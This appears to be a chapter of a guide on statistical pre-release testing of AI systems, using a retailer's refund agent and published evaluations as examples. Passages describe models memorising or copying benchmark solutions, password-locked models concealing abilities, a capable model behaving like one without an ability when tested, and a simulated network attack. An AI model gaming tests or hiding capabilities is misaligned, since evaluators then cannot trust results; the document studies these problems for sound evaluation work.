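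(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* when *r* is small. It also means that if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below the $50 option's threshold of four in 1,000 takes about 750.

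An early test of 200 requests can't show that the agent meets the threshold for either kind of release, because even with no wrong payments it only bounds the rate at 3/200, or 15 per 1,000. It may still help engineers find bugs.

The 95% means that an agent at or above the threshold would pass at most 5% of the time. It is not the chance that a passing agent is acceptable, which also depends on the prior, as in the worked case.

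Requiring a perfect record also produces false alarms. An agent that pays wrongly once in 10,000 requests has a tenth of the threshold failure rate, but it gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only 74% of the time. The retailer can reduce these false alarms by allowing a failure and running more trials. Each plan below has a 5% false pass rate for an agent exactly at the threshold.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | An agent failing 1 in 10,000 passes | An agent failing 1 in 2,000 passes |
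|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 97% | 39% |

As the last column shows, all three plans usually reject an agent that fails once in 2,000 requests, even though that is half the allowed failure rate. Reliably distinguishing such an agent from one at the threshold would take many more trials.

The second plan's 1,740 extra trials raise the chance of passing an agent that fails once in 10,000 by 18 percentage points. If a false alarm costs the retailer the whole $100,000 it would have saved, that improvement is worth about $18,000, so the larger test is worth choosing only if a trial costs less than about $10. If 3,000 trials cost $40,000, or about $13 each, the extra trials cost about $23,000, and the retailer should stay with 3,000.

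A clean run can also miss rare failures that do serious damage. Suppose the agent reveals another customer's order once in every 10,000 requests. By the same arithmetic, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials would miss this flaw, which would then occur about ten times a month after release. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Because random testing may rarely reach the conditions that cause the worst failures, the paper recommends accelerated testing, which concentrates on those conditions by, for example, injecting errors or making tools fail.

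Concentrating the trials on requests where a failure can happen can also reduce the number needed to measure its rate. Suppose the retailer knows that wrong payments can happen only when the order number is missing, which is true of 10% of requests. An overall rate of one in 1,000 is then a rate of one in 100 among those requests, so about 300 trials without a wrong payment are enough, instead of about 3,000. This depends entirely on the claim about missing order numbers, because the 300 trials would not reveal wrong payments on other requests.

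### Looking at the results early

Suppose the retailer planned to require no failures in 3,000 trials, but the agent makes one wrong payment. Someone on the team points out that one failure in 4,740 would also have been a pass, so they run another 1,740. If a second failure turns up, they can extend the test to 6,300 trials.

Each plan has a 5% false pass rate if the retailer chooses it in advance. But an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 requests passes 7.6% of the time if the retailer is willing to extend the test once, and 9.4% if it is willing to extend it twice. The extensions give a bad agent more chances to pass, even if everyone on the team is honest.

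Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a more general result. They study AI systems that generate and grade answers until one seems good enough to release, but their argument applies to any repeated check against a fixed threshold. If a bad system has at least a chance *c* of passing each check, whatever happened at earlier checks, the chance of a false release within *T* checks is at least 1 − e^(−*cT*). When *c* is 1%, that chance is at least 63% after a hundred checks, and if the checks never stop, a false release is certain. Repeatedly checking one growing set of results usually increases the risk less, because each check shares most of its data with the one before.

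Stopping early to hold the agent is safe in this respect, since it can't turn a failure into a pass. It can also save a lot of money. An agent that wrongly pays 1% of requests has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in the first 300 trials. If it does, the zero-failure plan lets the retailer stop at that first failure and save the cost of at least 2,700 trials.

If the retailer wants the option to stop testing early and release, it can schedule the looks in advance and divide the permitted false pass rate among them. With three looks and a total rate of 5%, each look gets about 1.7%. To pass at the first look, the system then needs about 4,100 trials without a failure instead of 3,000.

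Always-valid methods let the team check results as often as it likes. Cho and Sun use an e-process, a running score that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and isn't expected to rise if the system is bad. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a bad system's score ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

For the refund agent, the retailer can build the score by comparing two failure rates, the threshold of one in 1,000 and a target of one in 10,000. Each correctly handled request multiplies the score by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009. Each wrong payment multiplies it by 0.0001 ÷ 0.001, or 0.1. If the agent really is at the threshold, these changes cancel out on average:

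0.999 × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

If the agent makes no wrong payments, its score reaches 20 after about 3,330 requests. That is about 330 more than the fixed plan needs, but the results can be checked at any time. With one wrong payment, the total rises to about 5,880, compared with 4,740 under the fixed plan. The choice of target also affects whether an acceptable agent passes. An agent that fails once in 2,000 requests is acceptable, but it has only about a 50% chance of ever passing because its score tends to fall over time.

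The retailer can do this calculation because it can check in the ledger whether each payment was right. Cho and Sun's method is for cases where testers have only an imperfect grader's scores. Testers collect wrong answers that the grader scored highly, then count a new score as evidence only to the extent that it stands out from those failures. On a set of coding tasks, this reduced premature releases of wrong answers compared with simpler stopping rules. The method's guarantee depends on the collected failures being at least as deceptive as those the system will produce later, which is hard to verify after the system changes.

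Some statisticians would object to any correction for early looks. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that once an experiment is over, usually only the numbers of successes and failures matter. Whether the experimenter planned the sample size or ran out of money doesn't change what we can infer about the failure rate. On this view, the retailer can check as often as it likes and release as soon as the probability that the agent is bad falls below 1/11.

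Both positions are sound, but they address different questions. Raiffa and Schlaifer's position is about what a decision maker with a given prior should believe now, while the false pass rate is how often a procedure clears bad systems, regardless of anyone's prior. The head of operations can reasonably use Raiffa and Schlaifer's approach for her own decision if she wrote down her prior beforehand and counts every trial. A regulator or customer who doesn't share her prior has more reason to ask for the false pass rate, and a retailer that has promised a 5% false pass rate has to correct for checking the results more than once.

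### A trial that left the decision open

Even a careful study can produce a result that doesn't settle the decision. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

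The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. These results suggest some benefit, though the pooled analysis was not originally planned.

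Suppose a developer would restrict its model if AI at least doubled a beginner's chance of success. The interval includes both a doubling, which would call for restriction, and no effect or a small hindrance, which would not. A developer that releases unless someone demonstrates the danger would still release, and one that restricts until someone rules the danger out would still restrict. Neither would change its plan because of the trial, so the result had no value to either in Raiffa and Schlaifer's sense. A developer whose threshold was a tripling would have learned more, because the interval makes an effect that large unlikely for a typical task.

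The trial looked more useful when Hong and colleagues planned it. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard approximation suggests that raising that chance to 80% would have taken around 320 people per group, more than four times as many.

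The planning error was in the base rate, the share of people who succeed without AI. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate it. Planners could also calculate what a study would be worth under several base rates, including a very low one, before choosing its size. The step-by-step measure may be the better choice because it provides evidence even from people who never finish, but a developer would first have to decide how much progress should trigger a restriction. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results can't settle a decision about current models.

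### When the numbers are guesses

One objection to this method is that nobody knows the prior chance that a system is bad, and that harms such as a leaked address or a lost customer have no price. Using invented numbers in a formula may only make a hunch look rigorous. A manager who wants to skip a test can also easily justify it by choosing a prior that makes the test appear worthless.

Raiffa and Schlaifer reply that the decision maker uses such weights anyway. Someone who releases the agent has treated the chance of disaster as low enough, whether or not they wrote it down. Without explicit weights, Raiffa and Schlaifer argue, people fall back on conventional figures such as 0.05 and 0.95, which they treat with "superstitious awe". The analysis can also start with units other than money. A clinic director choosing between two drugs can count patients cured, then ask how many extra cures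 would make up for the new drug's side effects. Raiffa and Schlaifer also recommend formal analysis only for the parts of a decision where it seems likely to be worth the effort.

Srivastava and Sah are more cautious about single probabilities. They allow an organisation to express its confidence in other ways, such as structured expert judgement, as long as someone independent can trace how the evidence led to the conclusion. They also point out that organisations without enough evidence still make a choice, and either deploy too much or invest too little.

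A practical answer is to use ranges and see whether the choice of tests changes. Medicine offers a precedent, since Ades (2004) describes growing interest there in using the value of information both to decide whether more research is needed and to check how sensitive a decision is to its assumptions. For the refund agent, the retailer can repeat the worked case with priors from 5% to 40%:

| Prior chance that the agent is bad | Action without a test | Value of stronger test | Value of weaker test, once | Value of weaker test, twice |
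|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 10% | Hold | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 20% | Hold | 0.52 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 40% | Hold | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The stronger test is the most valuable in every row, so if the tests cost about the same, people who disagree about the prior can still agree on which one to run. They may still disagree about whether to run it. At a cost of $40,000, or 0.4, it is worth running only if the prior is between about 5.5% and 26%. Below that range, the retailer is already fairly confident in releasing. Above it, a pass still justifies release until the prior reaches about 47%, but the expected gain is too small to cover the cost of the test. The head of operations therefore only needs to judge whether her prior falls inside the range.

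A team can vary the estimate of harm in the same way. With the prior at 20%, doubling the harm of a bad release to −20 lowers the value of the stronger test from 0.52 to 0.32. The value falls because the retailer would hold without the test in either case, while bad agents that pass the test now do twice as much harm. The more harmful a bad release would be, the more accurate a test must be to justify releasing the system.

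For extreme harms, the calculation is mostly useful for working out how accurate the test would have to be. If a bad release is worth −1,000 and the other figures stay the same, a pass can justify release only if the test misses fewer than about one bad system in 280. Testers usually can't show that level of accuracy, because they would need to try the test on hundreds of systems known to be bad. When they can't, a pass on this test alone shouldn't lead to a release, and the developer has to reduce the possible harm or find other evidence.

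## First stage: testing whether the system works at all

In the retailer's first and cheapest test, testers send the refund agent requests that any usable agent should handle. The retailer uses the result only to decide whether to spend $40,000 on the reliability test.

In this stage, the testers freeze the version, build a test environment, check that the scoring works, run the favourable cases, and apply the exit criterion. The first three steps take most of the effort, because when an agent fails an easy test, the test itself may be faulty.

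### Fixing the version and building the environment

The testers record the dated release of the model, the agent's written instructions, its tools, the refund policy and the payment limit, and nobody changes them until the stage ends. If an engineer rewords the instructions after the thirtieth request, the results come from two different agents, neither fully tested. The Department of Defense guidebook lists rapid configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI systems.

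The environment needs a copy of the order database filled with invented customers, and a payment tool that writes to a test ledger without moving money. The safeguards stay on, because a badly built safeguard can stop a working agent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes such a case in simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. A second model had to approve each change to the database, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation the order's status appeared at character 950, so the second model rejected a legitimate order change five times, and the system gave up. A few easy requests would expose a fault like this before the expensive tests begin.

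Testers can check the environment by running something whose result they already know. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports that it validated its setup for this coding benchmark by reproducing OpenAI's published results for the model GPT-5.4. It also found and fixed some faults in the testing software during its first large runs. The retailer has no published result to reproduce, so a member of the refund staff works through a few requests using only the agent's tools. If she can't find an order with the lookup tool, the agent probably can't either.

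### Checking the scorer

The scorer is the program, person or other model that decides whether an answer is correct. Two audits OpenAI published in 2026 show how badly a widely used scorer can fail.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem by writing a fix that passes a set of automated tests. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

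OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and the flawed problems could account for most of the remaining 19.1%. The slowdown may therefore have reflected flaws in the test rather than a limit of the models.

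Memorisation, by contrast, raised scores. Developers train models on public code, which includes these problems and their solutions, and every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes.

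OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

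By then the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed some of them, equal to at least 10% of the whole set. It could have done so by guessing a hidden requirement, remembering the original fix, submitting a partial fix that the tests accepted, or copying the solution from the project's records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions this way.

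When the scorer is a language model, checking only that its verdicts are consistent can miss its errors. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and scored them in several ways, including comparing the final state of the database with an answer key and having a small language model (GPT-4.1-mini) judge the transcript. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 conversations that failed against the key, the judge passed 929.

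An answer key can also be mistaken, so two people labelled 120 of the conversations independently and then settled their disagreements. They confirmed that in 11 conversations the agent had changed the database when the policy allowed no change, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. They judged 55 conversations correct in every respect.

| Scorer | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
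|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Answer key | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule uses no language model. It compares whether the database changed with whether the request should have changed it. It ignores what the change was, and it missed 25 cases in which the agent was right to change something but got the content or timing wrong. There were only eleven forbidden changes, and both labellers worked for the same organisation, so the exact ranking of the scorers is uncertain. The stronger judge's result is still a useful warning, because giving it the policy made it stricter and it then marked most of the good conversations as failures along with the bad ones.

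For the refund agent, testers can write next to each request whether a refund is due, how much it should be and who should receive it. A program then compares these entries with the test ledger. This comparison also catches wrong amounts, which Im's rule would miss. Before using the program, the testers try it on made-up outcomes, such as a correct refund, a refund to the wrong account, and a polite promise of a refund with no payment.

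They should also feed it a run that crashed, which the program should record as an error, as the AGO software does. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a standard format for evaluation records that limits what counts as proof that an agent acted. A record of the payment tool being used counts, but a customer's message or a judge's opinion does not.

### When success is bad news

The logic of this stage reverses when the test is for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. Good evidence that the model lacks the capability can end the inquiry for that version, but if the model succeeds, testers turn to its safeguards. One reason Anthropic gives for testing its models' hacking ability is that knowing what a model can do helps it design appropriate safeguards.

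A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. One verified success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, even if later attempts fail. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers wrote a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped too soon.

How much a failure proves depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if the ability was there. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let *q* be the chance that the testers would bring it out if it does. If the test never reports a success by mistake, the probability that the model has the ability after a failed test is:

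*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 50%. A failure on a careless test with a *q* of 20% lowers the probability only to 44%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. A failure on a test with a *q* of 95% lowers it to about 5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, extends this reasoning to tests that sometimes succeed against safe models too. The evidence from a failed test then depends on the gap between its success rates against unsafe and safe models. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure is strong evidence that the model is safe. Matching that evidence with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 harmless answers, if an unsafe model gave a harmful answer once per 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. But if the procedure succeeded 90%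 of the time against both, its failure would provide no evidence. Kaur chose these rates for illustration.

Repeating a weak test helps only if the attempts can fail for different reasons. If ten testers all forget to give the model a web browser, for example, they have in effect made one attempt.

Testers can estimate *q*, which is not directly observable, by using models known to have a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* describes models that researchers trained to reveal an ability only when given a password. Testers without the password then try to elicit the ability, and the share of models on which they succeed is an estimate of *q*. The estimate is too high if abilities that arise in ordinary training are harder to elicit than planted ones.

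### What good elicitation includes

In elicitation, testers try to get the best performance a model is capable of. When they test for a dangerous capability, this removes reasons for failure other than inability, as tidy requests do for the refund agent. METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, aims for a score that reflects what people could plausibly get from the model by improving it after training. Attackers may write better prompts than the developer did, or train the model further, so testing the model only as shipped can underestimate the risk.

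*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, lists the main steps. Testers give the model the tools the task requires, often including a web browser and a way to run code. They allow many attempts if a real attacker could also keep trying. They read the transcripts to find failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool returning an error, and fix the cause. They can also train the model on similar tasks. Outside evaluators should get a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied.

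The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, adds rules for the experiment itself in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The protocol asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report both the techniques that helped and those that didn't. It also asks them to keep the tasks they use for tuning separate from the final test. Otherwise they may mistake a prompt that suits only the tuning tasks for a general improvement. AISI also matches its effort to the attacker it has in mind, because a lone amateur can't build setups as elaborate as a well-funded group can.

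These choices can have large effects. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points to METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes of model version. A report that a model "cannot" do something is therefore hard to use unless it also describes the tools, prompts, budget and number of attempts.

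*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that, even with excellent elicitation, tests of behaviour can show the least a model is capable of but not the most, unless the model cooperates. A sufficiently capable model that recognises a test could behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. On this account, pushing the same model harder doesn't solve the problem, though changing the evaluator can. The paper also predicts that small random changes to a concealing model's internal numbers should restore its hidden performance, which would give testers a different way to check for concealment.

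Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* focuses more on mundane failures, which can happen even when a model isn't hiding anything. Testers often train a model on human demonstrations to bring out an ability, but the model might perform better with strategies that no human would use. The training may also need more examples than the testers have.

A finding that a model cannot do something therefore depends on the assumptions that the testers' methods were good enough and that the model wasn't holding back. Both are easier to defend if the model is weak at all the related skills. There is more reason to doubt them if the model writes excellent software but fails every hacking task.

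### Setting a margin for later improvements

A developer also has to allow for what people will learn to do with the model after release. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. The European Commission's code calls for developers to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their evaluations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. METR (2025) includes margins in its example of a company safety framework.

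A developer can set the margin by subtracting the expected improvement from the level that would be dangerous. Suppose a developer believes a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Its records show that new techniques raised the scores of earlier models by up to 15 percentage points in the year after their release. The developer then requires safeguards for any model that scores 45% or higher, including one that scores 50% today.

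If the score is still climbing when the testers reach their spending limit, an attacker with a larger budget will probably get further, and the margin has to cover that. The margin should also be wider if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because it can't take them back when someone finds a better technique. A wider margin causes more false alarms, so the developer should choose the width before seeing the score.

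### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, show what a success and a failure can each establish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt.

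Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in 10 attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but they don't establish how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%, so an attacker might need anywhere from about 15 attempts per success to fewer than two, on average. This result is enough for a developer whose rule is "restrict access if the model can complete the attack", but estimating how much it would cost criminals to use the model requires more attempts.

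The success also applies only to the test conditions. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. On "The Last Ones", performance had kept improving up to the token limit.

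That caution soon proved justified. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version (checkpoint) of the same model finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The conclusion "Mythos Preview cannot do this," drawn from the earlier failure, would have been wrong about a model with the same name a few weeks later.

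The rise from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result proves that the newer version can finish that simulation, but not that the older one couldn't.

### When every version passes

A test is saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks is now saturated. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task.

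Models with quite different abilities can get a perfect score on six tasks. If the six were a random sample of similar tasks, a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six, and a model that could solve 80% would have a 26% chance. The test can't reliably distinguish either model from one that solves 99%.

AISI keeps the token limit partly to delay saturation. Without it, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate the length of task a model can handle. The limit makes models easier to compare, but scores under it understate what they can do, so those scores shouldn't be used to claim that a model lacks an ability. The institute is building harder simulations with active defenders.

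Saturation does little harm when the capability is useful. The retailer wants every candidate agent to pass its easy requests. Once they all do, the test can't help the retailer choose among them, but a sudden drop in scores after an update would still show that something had broken. For a dangerous capability, saturation means the developer knows that the model has passed one threshold but can't tell how close the model is to the next.

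Tests can saturate within one product cycle. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although broken tasks make both figures unreliable. A test plan for a dangerous capability should therefore specify the score at which testers will switch to a harder test, and they should have that test ready in advance.

### Running the stage for the refund agent

The retailer's decision table requires the agent to handle at least 48 of 50 simple requests correctly. The agent's replies vary between runs, so the testers send each request four times, 200 in all. They count a request as handled correctly only if the agent gets it right all four times, and they write this rule into the plan before the first run.

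In 30 of the 50 cases the customer is owed a refund, and in the other 20 the policy clearly rules one out. An agent that pays everyone scores 30, and one that refuses everyone scores 20, so both fail. The refusal cases need deliberate planning, because a test with few of them gives an agent few chances to pay when it shouldn't. In Im's study, agents without extra safeguards made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of retail ones. Im suggests this may be because relatively few of the retail tasks called for a refusal.

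Suppose the agent handles 44 of the 50 correctly in the first run. The testers read the transcripts and find that five of the six failures involve purchase dates. Whoever copied the database put the day before the month, but the lookup tool expects the month first. A kettle bought on 3 April appears to date from 4 March, so the agent refuses the refund as too late. The agent followed the policy using the date it received, so the fault is in the test. The testers keep the first result on file, correct the copy and repeat all 200 requests, because repeating only the failures would give the agent extra chances to pass.

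This time the agent handles 49 of the 50 correctly. In the remaining case, a customer paid partly with a gift card, and in one run out of four the agent sends the full price to her bank card. The agent has met the exit criterion, but the engineers can fix this error now by adding a sentence to its instructions. That creates a new version, so the testers run the 200 requests again before starting the early attack test.

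The criterion is fairly strict. An agent that makes a random mistake in 1% of runs would fail it nearly a third of the time. The retailer can accept this because repeating the stage costs little, and a mistake on an easy request is worth investigating anyway.

A pass shows that the agent can read a clear message, find the order, apply the policy and refund the right amount, but not that it meets the limit of one wrong refund per 1,000 requests. Even 200 independent requests would be far too few to show that, and these are 50 requests repeated four times. The testers also chose them to be easy, so the result sets no upper bound on how often the agent will make wrong refunds when customers write in their own words.

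## Second stage: testing how reliably the whole system works in use

The refund agent can now handle simple requests in a test environment. In the second stage, testers estimate how often it will pay wrongly, refuse wrongly or leave a request unfinished when it serves real customers with the tools and staff support it will have after release. The estimate determines which kinds of release the decision table still allows.

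### What the rest of the system adds

A system can fail even when every part of it works as designed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant in which the search tool retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Someone who tested each separately might find nothing wrong. The refund agent could fail in the same way if the lookup tool returned last year's refund policy, the agent applied it accurately, and the employee approving the payment trusted the agent's explanation.

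Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users will, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. For the refund agent, the tests would include a customer who got an incomplete answer yesterday and writes again today.

Longer tasks also give the system more chances to fail. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. A task with twenty steps at 99% each succeeds about 82% of the time. A refund might take six steps: read the message, identify the customer, find the order, apply the policy, pay, and tell the customer. At 99% per step, the agent would get about 94% of refunds entirely right. To get 99.9% of them right, it would need about 99.98% on each step.

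Real steps are rarely independent, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently. Twenty steps at 99% each all succeed on only 80% of requests if no two steps fail on the same request, but on 99% if every step fails on the same 1% of requests. An agent may also correct an earlier mistake. The retailer therefore can't work out the agent's reliability from tests of its steps, and has to measure it on complete requests.

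### Four measures of reliability

The decision table already uses one measure, the failure rate per request, for both wrong refunds and needless refusals.

A failure rate doesn't reveal whether the agent fails now and then on every kind of request or every time on a few kinds. To find out, testers repeat the same request. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older pass@*k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If testers run a request *n* times and *c* runs succeed, they can estimate both:

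pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Each formula averages over every set of *k* observed runs, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains for pass@*k*. If the refund agent handles a request correctly in 9 of 10 runs, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 100%, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all five is only 50%.

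The same model can look very different on the two measures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, 20 times each.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so a vendor that reported only the best attempt at each task would make the model look excellent.

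If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on nearly half, so its failures must have been concentrated in the other tasks. Concentrated failures are easier to manage than random ones because they are easier to predict. A retailer whose agent always mishandles gift-card payments, for example, can send those requests to staff. The benchmark's simulated customers always cooperated, so success rates may be lower with real customers.

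Severity-weighted failure weights each failure by the damage it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores violations of a task's rules as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. In its customer-service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

The retailer can weight wrong refunds by their dollar amount. Its budget of $20,000 for 100,000 requests allows $200 in wrong refunds per 1,000 requests. An agent that makes four wrong refunds of $20 each per 1,000 requests loses $80, while one that makes a single wrong refund of $200 loses $200. The decision table would still require approval for the first agent's refunds above $50, because its limits are set as if every wrong refund could reach the cap. To judge the agent on dollars lost instead, the retailer has to change the table before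 testing and use a larger sample, since a few large refunds can dominate the total.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a weighted average can hide a rare disaster. For the same reason, the retailer keeps its rule of holding the agent back if it reveals another customer's order even once.

Recovery is how often, and how quickly, the system returns to an acceptable state after something goes wrong. The retailer loses almost nothing if an automatic check reverses a double payment within a minute, but the money has probably gone if an accountant finds the error a month later. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes recovery success and "time to safety" among its standard measures. It recommends setting a minimum acceptable result for each measure before the runs begin, and reporting the measures separately instead of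 combining them into one score.

### Replaying past conversations

One way to get realistic requests is to reuse old ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The method has five steps:

1. The team takes a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the rest.
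2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading procedure for each, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each behaviour moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

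Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those. The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment, and nine were behaviours such as lying about tools.

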